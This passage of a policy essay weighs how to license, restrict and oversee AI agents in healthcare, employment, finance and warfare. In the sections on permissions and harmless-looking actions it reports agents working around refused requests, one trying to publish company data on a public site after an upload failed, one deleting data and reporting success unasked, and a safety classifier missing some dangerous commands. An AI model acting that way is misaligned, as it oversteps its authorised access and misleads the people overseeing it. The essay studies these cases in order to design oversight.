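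A regulator could include such a limit in an agent's licence and raise it gradually. After n patients without a serious error, the error rate is probably below 3/n, so the next n patients should suffer fewer than three serious errors on average. If the regulator lets the total number of patients double at each stage, the expected number of serious errors per stage should stay below three as long as the record remains clean. Starting from 500 patients, it takes eleven doublings to pass a million. Neither the published proposals nor Utah's staged reviews work quite this way. ASCO AI in Oncology gives patient numbers for Nolla's first two stages, but not for the third.

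Such a scheme depends on someone being able to spot a serious error in any of those cases, but having physicians review a million of them would be expensive. The later stages would have to rely on other signs of harm, such as hospital admissions, which miss some errors and take time to appear. Errors that come in batches would also invalidate the calculation.

Sharfstein uses the example of an agent that adjusts blood pressure medicine to show that risk depends on the conditions of use. The agent may be safe when a patient's own physician recommends it and riskier when anyone can download the same software. He makes a similar point about federal reviews of AI models, which examine the model although the clinical risk depends on how a clinic uses it. The licensing proposals are partly consistent with this view, since Bergman's licence covers one setting.

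### California's approach

Some lawmakers would rather keep a licensed person in charge than license the agent. California's SB 903, a bill on AI in psychotherapy, lists five things that AI may not do unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them:

- make therapeutic decisions
- communicate with patients as part of therapy
- produce assessments, diagnoses, recommendations or treatment plans
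- detect emotions or mental states
- carry out screening or triage

The bill makes two main exceptions. A system with FDA authorization for talking to patients may do so without a professional's approval if it follows federal privacy law, but it still may not make therapeutic decisions. It may also score a standard questionnaire and send the result to a professional, but it may not use the score to judge how ill the person is. The bill also bans companies from offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

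The legislature passed SB 903, and as of September 29, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom had one day left to sign or veto it. A companion bill, AB 1979, went further and would have barred healthcare providers from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that state law reserves for licensed professionals.

Under rules like these, an agent's record makes little difference. An agent that had screened a million patients without a mistake would still need a professional's approval for the next one until lawmakers changed the rule. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that SB 903 puts "a clinician bottleneck" in front of screening tools when therapists are scarce. But a clinician may notice things that a short test of the software would not reveal. Sharfstein suggests that talking to a counseling agent may go well in moderation but badly for someone who does it more than 12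 hours a day.

California officials also say that existing law applies to AI. Rohit Chopra, the state's consumer services secretary, said on November 16, 2026 that companies using AI still need licences for work such as medicine and banking. "There is no AI exception," he said, according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules*, which cites Reuters. His agency is considering court action against companies that break state rules, but he did not name any. So a company that let an agent practise medicine in California would need either a licensed person who takes responsibility or a change in the law.

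In Utah, a licensed physician's name goes on every prescription, even at the stage when no physician sees it beforehand. But the original Doctronic agreement shielded physicians from state discipline merely for being the named prescriber. That is fair to a physician who never saw the case, but it means the name does little to protect the patient. Patients can still sue, and Utah requires the companies to carry insurance or cover claims themselves. However, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind the AI bears the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally would.

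### Whether examinations predict conduct

The first step in Bergman's proposal would exclude few leading models. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) notes that models already answer medical licensing questions almost perfectly. It also cites research in which scores dropped sharply when questions did not follow familiar patterns, so part of the models' success may come from recognizing the type of question.

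A person who passes a medical exam usually has many abilities that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a chart belongs to another patient. Examiners can take these abilities for granted because almost every adult has them. They can't assume the same of an agent, which may know more pharmacology than most doctors and still enter the right dose for the wrong patient.

Agents with the same exam score can also differ in risk. In one test of web agents that Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe, an agent scored zero whether it declined to answer or leaked a user's credit card details. Another study they cite found that strong models often overstated their confidence or failed to refer uncertain cases to a clinician. This is a serious problem for a staged licence, because a limited scope protects patients only if the agent recognizes when a case falls outside it.

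A better entrance exam would therefore include cases that the agent should hand over, and would penalize a dangerous answer more than a refusal. But a few hundred questions could not reveal rare errors, so most of the evidence has to come from supervised work. Evaluators rarely collect it. In a review that Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite, 83% of agent evaluations measured technical correctness, and only 5% followed the agents' behavior over time.

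Results from one clinic may not carry over to another. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a case where the vendor's good reports did not guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients. He wants every health system to test an agent locally. A licence would then be more like permission to begin supervised work at each new site.

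### Whether a licence survives an update

Bressman and colleagues propose retesting agents every year. If a company replaced an agent's model soon after a retest, patients would have an untested version for months. The proposed board could also order a company to patch a faulty model, and the patch would create a new version too.

The Doctronic agreement provides for regular updates to the system's clinical guidelines and safety settings, and for the use of patients' outcomes in its training. But the review stages depend on the number of patients, so an update does not by itself send the system back to the first stage. By the 1,250th patient, physicians may have reviewed several versions, none for long enough to support the limits in the table.

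The strictest solution is to follow Littlewood's advice for other software and restart the review after every change. This adds relatively little work for a large service. If a company updates its agent four times a year and physicians review 500 cases each time, they review 2,000 cases a year. That is 2% of the cases for an agent that sees 100,000 patients a year, but two-thirds for one that sees 3,000. Companies might also put off useful corrections to avoid another review.

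It could be cheaper to run old cases through the new version and have physicians review only those where its decision differs. If the two versions disagree on 2% of 1,250 past cases, physicians would review 25. This should work fairly well for Nolla's system, which decides from photographs and structured data. It would work less well for Doctronic's, which interviews the patient, because a new version might ask different questions and nobody can know how a past patient would have answered them. This method would also miss errors that both versions make.

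A reasonable compromise would be to retest the agent on old cases after every change, and to return it to supervised work when the company replaces the underlying model or gives the agent new powers. The company could deploy an emergency fix immediately, with a physician approving each decision until the new version has its own track record.

### Whether a regulator can suspend every copy

Licensing agents has an advantage over licensing people, because a company can switch off every copy of an agent within minutes, or correct them all together. When a medical board suspends a dangerous doctor, it stops one person. If thousands of doctors learned the same mistaken practice, retraining them could take years.

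But someone has to discover the problem first. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day, with a serious error in 1 of every 1,000, makes 70 serious errors between weekly reviews. A suspension may also miss other products with the same fault. Bressman and colleagues point out that one company may build a model, another may adapt it, and others may add tools to it. If Utah suspended one prescribing service, another service built on the same model could keep operating elsewhere. Bressman and colleagues also propose a public database of disciplined models, which would help if it recorded the underlying model as well as the product's name.

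Switching off every copy of an agent also stops all its useful work at once. In Bergman's rural clinic, the agent might be the only source of care, and a regulator would hesitate to suspend it over a fault that affects few patients. Suspension becomes harder the longer people rely on the agent, because fewer clinicians remain to take over and they may be out of practice. A licence could require the operator to keep a fallback, such as doctors available by video or an earlier version without the fault.

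Regulators can also suspend part of an agent's scope. Utah has removed two medicines, the sedative butalbital and the heart drug flecainide, from Doctronic's list without ending the pilot. It could also return one group of medicines to the stage where a physician approves each renewal, without changing how patients renew other medicines.

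## The case for restricting actions rather than whole roles

When Utah took two medicines off Doctronic's list, it blocked a few actions and left the rest of the job alone. Some people argue that restrictions on agents should generally work this way, because most of the work in a role is harmless or easy to undo. Excluding an agent from the whole role gives up all the safe work to prevent a few dangerous steps.

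In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) divide the job of arranging a patient's hospital discharge by action. Their hypothetical agent may read the patient's chart and compare medication lists on its own, and may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve. It may never sign the discharge order, send the instructions to the patient or change a standing medication order.

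The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the software company Dayos did something similar with its own IT help desk. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between programs, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't touch the last 10%, which includes security changes. The case study reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it doesn't give error rates.

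### Choosing the actions

Partnership on AI's three factors (stakes, reversibility and the powers an agent's design gives it) work best together. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending any message and making any payment, so a rule based on reversibility alone would stop an agent from confirming a lunch booking. If the rule considered only stakes, the agent couldn't edit an important contract, even one with a full version history that lets people undo the changes. The agent's powers matter because an agent that picks and combines its own tools can take dangerous actions that nobody thought to list.

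Approval doesn't make an action any easier to undo. As Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out, reversibility depends on the action and on the cost of rolling it back, whoever authorized it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an action completely:

- Someone has a full record of how things were before.
- The user can restore that state without anyone else's help.
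- No outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

A public post fails the third condition even if the agent deletes it a minute later. Restoring a backup can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a file from its saved copy erased changes that another person had made after the copy was saved.

People may disagree about how to classify an action. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from those that change nothing to those whose effects nobody can undo. Sufi then reviewed 148 of these ratings with an AI system's help and agreed with only 75. Most of the changes moved a tool to a less reversible class.

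### How sure an agent should be

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a formal rule for when an agent may act alone. Each action *a* has a severity, R(*a*), and the agent may take it alone only if the probability that the action is properly authorized is at least α(R(*a*)), a threshold that never falls as severity rises. "Properly authorized" means that the agent has understood the task, relied on acceptable evidence, followed a permitted method and stayed within its authority.

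Armesto and Kolb don't say how high the threshold should be, but *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives one from costs. Suppose asking a person costs c, a wrong action costs w, and the agent is right with probability q. Acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − q)w, so the agent should ask whenever

q < 1 − c/w

If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and takes 30 seconds, asking costs 25 cents.

| Cost of a wrong action | Confidence needed to act alone |
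|---|---|
| $25 | 99% |
| $2,500 | 99.99% |
| $250,000 | 99.9999% |

The formula assumes that asking always prevents the error. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, asking is worth half as much, and the first threshold drops to 98%. The formula also needs an accurate q, and the expected cost rises if the agent is consistently overconfident or underconfident. Whether agents know when they are unsure is an empirical question, but even if they do, it hardly helps in the last row, because by the rule of three, confirming that an agent is right 99.9999% of the time takes 3 million decisions without an error. For the most serious actions, requiring approval every time is therefore safer than relying on the agent's confidence.

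### Checkpoints, limits and permissions

A *fixed checkpoint* stops the agent at a chosen step every time, however good its work looks. IMDA suggests checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions, for unusual behavior (such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median), and wherever users want them, such as for purchases above a certain price. Some evidence suggests that checkpoints on irreversible actions alone can help. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents whose users falsely accused them of mistakes, which led some agents to undo correct work. One safeguard blocked destructive commands until the agent cited evidence from its files or the user confirmed a second time. It cut these harmful corrections by about 72%, although the agents still often admitted to mistakes they had not made.

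With *escalation*, the agent stops only when it is unsure or the case falls outside its scope. Safin and Balta describe a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to a department. The designers considered having an expert approve every email, but as the sorting became more accurate, they dropped that checkpoint and sent only low-confidence cases to an expert. This is reasonable for sorting mail, since a department that receives the wrong document can notice the mistake, but it would be a poor model for payments.

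*Spending and rate limits* cap the total damage without anyone having to judge each action. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200. IMDA also describes a payroll agent at the company Terminal 3. The head of human resources sets a ceiling on each month's bank transfer, and the hardware blocks anything above it. A limit doesn't prevent the first wrong payment, and it has to cover all copies of an agent together. If 10,000 copies make the same mistake on the same day, a $200 limit on each still allows a loss of $2 million.

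*Staged execution* puts a draft or pending step before the final one. The agent holds a fare instead of buying the ticket, or writes to a provisional record that someone later makes official. Anyone who spots a mistake before the final step can discard the draft. But without a check at that point, staging only delays the error. Some actions, such as injecting a drug, have no draft version.

*Narrow permissions* make an action impossible for the agent. The operator can withhold a tool, or build it to reject certain targets or amounts. IMDA prefers such controls to written instructions, which the agent may ignore. But the agent may find another way to get the same result. After a programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, the agent tried a different approach. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent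 inside the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check stopped it. Operators therefore have to restrict the outcome, such as company data leaving the network, as well as the obvious tool for causing it.

### What review costs

The best argument for restricting only some actions is the labor needed to review all of them. If agents take a million actions a day and each review takes 30 seconds, reviewing every action would require about 1,040 people doing nothing else for eight hours a day.

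| Share of actions reviewed | Reviews per day | Hours per day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 8,333 | 1,042 |
| 22% | 220,000 | 1,833 | 229 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 83 | 10 |

A company whose agents do that much work can afford ten reviewers but perhaps not a thousand, so the case for action-level rules depends on how many actions need review.

The most encouraging figure is Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of its customers' tool uses were irreversible, which would put a company slightly below the last row. But some tool uses only read or search. If about a fifth of tool uses change anything, 0.8% of tool uses is roughly 4% of actions, and the company needs about 40 reviewers. Also, nearly half of the tool uses were in software engineering, where earlier versions are often easy to restore, and Anthropic could not always tell real work from tests.

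Waghmare and Sufi's results are less encouraging. They applied their approval rule to records of 1,209 ordinary test tasks, in which agents had used tools 8,761 times. The rule covers actions that are hard to reverse and some that could send out information the agent has read. It would have required approval 1,904 times, or for 22% of tool uses. A much cruder rule, which requires approval for every change to data, would have required it 1,895 times. Sorting actions by reversibility therefore saved no reviewing in these tasks. One likely reason is that many of the tasks simulated customer service and office work, where a change often affects someone else.

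The share of risky actions may also grow. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studied 177,436 publicly available agent tools and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyze, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are growing fast.

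Anthropic argues that governments should not require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from looser rules, but independent evidence also indicates that too many approval requests can backfire. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. Requiring approval for trivial actions can therefore lead users to stop reviewing serious ones too.

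### Actions that look harmless

One objection is that nobody may recognize a serious action in time. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when not to act. In one case, an instruction to archive certain items was changed to one to delete far more. The agent, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, deleted them and reported success without asking for confirmation. A fixed checkpoint on mass deletion would have caught this, because it doesn't rely on the agent to notice the danger.

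Rules are harder to write when the same command can be harmless or disastrous. Grigorev's agent used a command that would have been fine for removing duplicates but was ruinous for the course platform. Approval requests often show only the command, so the person approving it may not see the difference either. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that requests also show whether the user could recover from the action. Operators can also base rules on what an action affects, such as live customer data, and treat unfamiliar actions as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do. These rules are safer but require approval for more actions.

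Small steps can also add up to serious harm. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 language models edit documents and then reverse each edit. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type and then merged them again. A perfect model would restore the original. After 20 edits, three leading models from early 2026 had corrupted a quarter of the content on average. That is equivalent to losing about 1.4% per edit, although the damage came from occasional severe errors. Newer models may do better, but the problem for action-level rules remains. Each edit is reversible if someone keeps the old version, so no checkpoint would stop it. By the time anyone notices the damage, people may have relied on the corrupted document.

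Armesto and Kolb accept this point and require rules for sequences as well as for single steps. A company may allow an employee to draft payments and to approve them, but not to do both for the same payment. For documents, an operator could compare the current version with a saved one after every few edits, or cap the total change between reviews. The order of steps also matters. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that an early irreversible step limits what anyone can correct later. Reviewing a plan before that step is better than reviewing each step after it.

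### Rules that depend on a model's judgment

If a model decides which actions are dangerous, the rule won't stop dangerous actions that the model misjudges as safe. Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate classifier to block actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands and missed about one in nine. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

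Supporters of action-level rules can reply that only some of the rules need a model's judgment. An operator can use fixed permissions and checkpoints for the worst known actions, and a classifier for the many cases that are hard to define in advance. People also make mistakes when they write fixed rules, but others can read and correct those rules before an accident. Checkpoints that rely on human approval can still fail. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents working under user-written rules took 148 actions beyond what the task called for, and users had personally approved 133 of them.

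### When approval amounts to exclusion

An agent saves little work if people have to approve almost everything it does. Suppose a share s of actions needs approval, reviewing an action takes time r, and doing it by hand takes time h. People then spend s × r/h of the time they would spend without the agent. If an action takes two minutes by hand and 30 seconds to review, reviewing 22% of actions takes 5.5% of the original time. If every action needs a 90-second review, reviewing takes 75%. Once s × r reaches h, the agent saves no time, and a company has little reason to use it unless it improves the quality of the work.

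*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) makes a similar point about high-stakes tasks, where careful monitoring may make an agent cost more than a person. It also asks how many agents one expert can oversee without getting too tired or missing too many errors. An employer could get around that limit by letting reviewers approve actions without properly checking them, but then, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the written policy allows.

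Requiring approval can also amount to exclusion because it leaves the decisions to a person. During the first stage of Utah's pilots, a physician approves every prescription, so the physician is still the prescriber and the system is an assistant. Some work also leaves no time for approval. A surgeon makes many irreversible cuts, and stopping for approval before each one could itself harm the patient. In a role like that, restricting the dangerous actions would keep an agent out as surely as excluding it from the role.

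## The case for keeping some decisions with people whatever the error rate

Most arguments for restricting agents depend on the risk of harmful mistakes, but some would hold even if agents stopped making them. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who built the early chatbot ELIZA, made one such argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum found the question itself obscene. He thought computers should not do certain jobs even if they could do them well, because those jobs call for respect and understanding between people.

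Defenders of such exclusions make three separate claims. First, someone must be answerable for a grave decision, and punishable if it was wrongful. Second, people have a right to be heard by a person before anyone decides their fate. Third, people should keep control over decisions about force and liberty. On any of these views, the exclusion would stand even if the error rate fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion.

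### California's rule on dismissals

Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on September 30, 2026. From July 1, 2027, California employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely mainly on one, a person must corroborate its output, and they may not use any output that person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) covers systems that use AI or statistics to produce a score, classification or recommendation, so the law would apply to an AI agent that chose which workers to dismiss. Tobey and colleagues note that no other state had such a ban when the legislature passed the bill.

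California's law on firing by AI makes no exception for accurate systems. *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, as saying that AI systems have "been prone to errors, bias, and misjudgments" and that AI must remain a tool under human control. Only the second reason would still apply to a system that made no errors.

Other new California laws reserve whole jobs for people. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes one that requires public school employees to be human and another that stops California State University from replacing its faculty with AI. These laws protect jobs, which is a separate reason to exclude AI agents, so they give little guidance on which decisions are too dangerous or grave to leave to an agent.

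### Someone to answer for the decision

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a well-known version of the accountability argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers had warned that it might choose targets badly. Its commander didn't pick the target and couldn't have predicted it. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be pointless. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

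In most civilian work, a company can take on much of the responsibility at issue in this argument. Employers already pay for harm that their staff negligently cause on the job, and an insurer can make sure the money is there. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund or deletes a customer's files, the customer mainly wants compensation and doesn't need a person to blame.

Deterrence is harder, because a company may treat a small penalty as a business expense. SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a proper review takes $50 of a manager's time, an employer saves money by skipping it unless the chance of a penalty is more than 1 in 10. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which makes skipping reviews riskier, but only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. Workers can't sue under it, as the law professor Robin Feldman says in a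 comment quoted in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

An insurer, like an AI agent, can't go to prison, and it can't explain to a worker why she lost her job. But the law can make one person answer for work that others did. Chief executives of American listed companies must certify financial reports that their staff and software prepare, and they can face ten years in prison for knowingly certifying a false one. A similar rule could make a named executive answer for an agent and give that executive the power to stop it. The accountability argument would then support allowing agents on that condition rather than excluding them.

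Sparrow's case is harder because everyone involved may have been careful. Better measurement of the weapon's error rate would help, because a commander who knows that it attacks the wrong people in 1 of every 1,000 strikes and uses it anyway is responsible for taking that risk, as with artillery that sometimes misses. A commander who has no idea how the weapon fails is responsible for recklessness at most. So this argument depends partly on what people know about the error rate, even though it sets no limit on the rate itself.

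Insisting that someone be held responsible can also lead to blaming the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the passengers, the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame and protect the technology, even with little real control over what happened.

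### A hearing from a person

The right to be heard is much older than computers. In 1723 an English court ordered Cambridge University to restore Richard Bentley's degrees because the university had revoked them without hearing him. One judge remarked that even God had let Adam make his defence before passing sentence.

The US Supreme Court applied the idea to dismissals in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). James Loudermill, a school security guard, had stated on his job application that he had no felony convictions. The board found a felony conviction and dismissed him for dishonesty. Loudermill said he had thought the offence was a misdemeanour. The Court held that public employees who can be dismissed only for cause must first have a chance to respond. It reasoned that even when the facts are clear, dismissal may not be the right response, and that the employee's best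 chance to persuade the employer is before it acts.

An error rate for dismissals makes sense only once people have agreed on what counts as a wrongful one, and people hold hearings partly to argue about that. A system can measure to the second how long a warehouse worker's scanner sat idle, but that measurement doesn't settle whether the worker should lose the job if their father died that week.

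The Court has also defended hearings on grounds of accuracy. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, it weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of error and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. Under that test, the case for a hearing weakens as p falls. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected the same year that the Court had left out dignity, meaning people's interest in taking part in decisions about themselves, whatever the result.

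A worker facing dismissal who cares about accuracy should want both an agent and a hearing, if the agent makes fewer mistakes than managers do. Suppose managers are wrong in 6 of every 100 dismissals they propose, an agent is wrong in 3, and a hearing catches two-thirds of either's mistakes. Managers who hold hearings would wrongly dismiss 2 people, fewer than the 3 an agent would wrongly dismiss without hearings. With hearings, the agent would wrongly dismiss only 1.

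The harder case is an agent that holds the hearing itself, reads the worker's explanation and sometimes changes its decision. If it also makes fewer mistakes than a person would, those who still object must believe that the listener has to be human. They can argue that another person knows what losing a job is like and has to face the worker when announcing the decision. That may matter a great deal to some workers, while others would rather explain themselves to a patient agent than to a supervisor who dislikes them.

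Experiments provide clearer evidence that people value having a say than that they need a human listener. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, had students work towards goals that an experimenter set. Students who could give their opinion rated the procedure as fairer than those who could not, even if they spoke only after the experimenter had fixed the goal. Evidently, people value having a say even when it doesn't affect the outcome. The result also suggests that an employer could make a hearing feel fair even if the decision had already been made.

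### Europe's rule on automated decisions

The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, comes closest to making the right to be heard by a person general law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, links this right to human dignity and says it aims to protect people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. It also interprets the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

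GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR* lists the article's three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender may therefore let an agent refuse a loan without anyone checking beforehand, as long as the applicant can take the matter to a person afterwards. In practice, this is closer to a right of appeal than to a rule excluding agents.

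If the right to a human decider belongs to the person being judged, it makes sense to let them consent to an automated decision instead. Consent is a less convincing exception at work, where an employee may feel unable to refuse. Since 1978, French data protection law has barred judges from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality, even if that person consents.

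Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would have moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposed the plan. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise draft among the member states had dropped the change. In October 2026, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the governments had agreed on their position but the European Parliament had not, so the existing article still applied.

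### What a signature satisfies

Both the Californian and the European rules apply most strictly to decisions that a machine makes alone, so an employer might try to escape them by having a person sign off on the machine's decisions. The researcher Ben Wagner calls this "quasi-automation". SmarterArticles, a pseudonymous blog, gives the example of an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. In response to press reports, Amazon said that supervisors could override the system. The company had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in roughly a year, at a site with about 2,500.

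SB 947 requires someone to look at the case, not just to have the power to override the output. But the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a faulty scanner recorded a worker as idle, the scanner's log will contain the same error. The reviewer may interview witnesses or read the worker's file, but doesn't have to. The worker learns about the system only from a notice that comes with the decision, and the law provides no hearing before or after the decision. The notice must name someone the worker can contact for more information, but that person has no duty to reconsider the decision.

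A reviewer's signature alone therefore does not protect the right to be heard. It gives the public someone to blame, but that person may have had only two minutes to review the case and no way to question the score. Whether the review prevents errors is a factual question that depends on how many errors reviewers catch.

European courts and British lawmakers have tried to close this gap. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score, so an employee's signature on the refusal doesn't necessarily take the case outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In Britain, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR*.

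The EU's AI Act adds duties for the companies that build and use high-risk systems, including some in hiring, credit scoring and education. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing these systems must be able to understand the systems' limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the machine, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

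*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check human oversight, from simple checklists to costly experiments that test whether it works. A checklist could confirm that a reviewer exists and has a stop button. An experiment could add wrong outputs to the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer misses. Neither would show whether the person affected by the decision had a fair hearing.

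### Control over force and liberty

Prisons, police forces and armies depend on thousands of people who can refuse an order. On November 9, 1989, the officer in charge of a Berlin Wall crossing opened the gate to a growing crowd without orders. An AI agent that carried out every instruction correctly would have kept the gate shut. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to a few leaders would remove this check on power.

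The case for keeping military decisions with people gets stronger as agents become more reliable, because an army that never errs or hesitates is more useful to a tyrant. Insurance would not help, since nobody could compensate a population that had lost control of its army. Requiring a person's signature would help only if that person could refuse to sign and others would respect the refusal.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin takes the opposing view in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), arguing that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than people do, because soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion. If he is right, keeping soldiers involved in every firing decision would lead to more civilian deaths. Ships have automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor may have only seconds to react. The control argument doesn't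 require a person to approve each of those shots. It is most convincing for decisions to start a war, attack people or imprison them, where many officials now have a chance to object.

Courts have so far left prison sentences to judges. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, but not to let it determine the sentence.

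Presidents Biden of the United States and Xi of China affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The affirmation is a political statement rather than a treaty, and it provides no way to check compliance. A US defense law passed the next month made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

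Commitments on other weapons are looser. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve each strike. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more definite agreement, that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (2026) reported that none of the written statements released after the talks contained it, so for now the evidence for it is Bessent's own description.

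### When one argument stands in for another

A simple test is to ask someone who supports an exclusion whether they would drop it if agents made no errors. If so, they need evidence about error rates. If not, such evidence can't settle the matter, and using it may weaken their case.

Suppose a union defends SB 947 by pointing to workers whom software wrongly dismissed, and a vendor then shows that its new system makes a tenth as many mistakes as managers do. If the union's concern was that nobody listened to those workers, a lower error rate wouldn't address it. Neither would a law built around checking the software's output, so the union should have asked for workers to get a hearing.

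The AI Act requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, when the match comes from certain systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies this by the consequences of an incorrect match. A nearly perfect system would remove most of that worry, but it would also be better at tracking protesters, so people who fear surveillance need an objection that doesn't depend on false matches.

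Supporters of human control over nuclear weapons often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. His story is good evidence that a person can catch a machine's mistake, but it is a weak argument for permanent human control, because better sensors might have avoided the false alarm and another officer might have believed it.

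A company's promise that someone will take responsibility for an agent's errors doesn't make the agent safer. A hospital may name a physician as responsible for every prescription its agent writes, and an insurer may cover every claim, without preventing any overdoses. Excluding agents for the sake of accountability can also lead to more deaths. This happens if an agent makes fewer fatal errors than pharmacists do but is kept out so that there is always a pharmacist to punish, when a named executive could answer for the agent instead.

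## How often agents fail, and whether rare failures can be measured

To know whether an agent makes fewer fatal errors than pharmacists do, someone has to count both. Observers have counted pharmacists' mistakes in real pharmacies, but most of the evidence about agents comes from tests, which record how often an agent completes a task rather than how often it does harm. An agent can fail harmlessly by writing a program that doesn't run, or complete its task and delete a customer's records along the way. Tests therefore give a rough idea of how error-prone agents are, but only weak evidence about serious errors.

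### Time horizons

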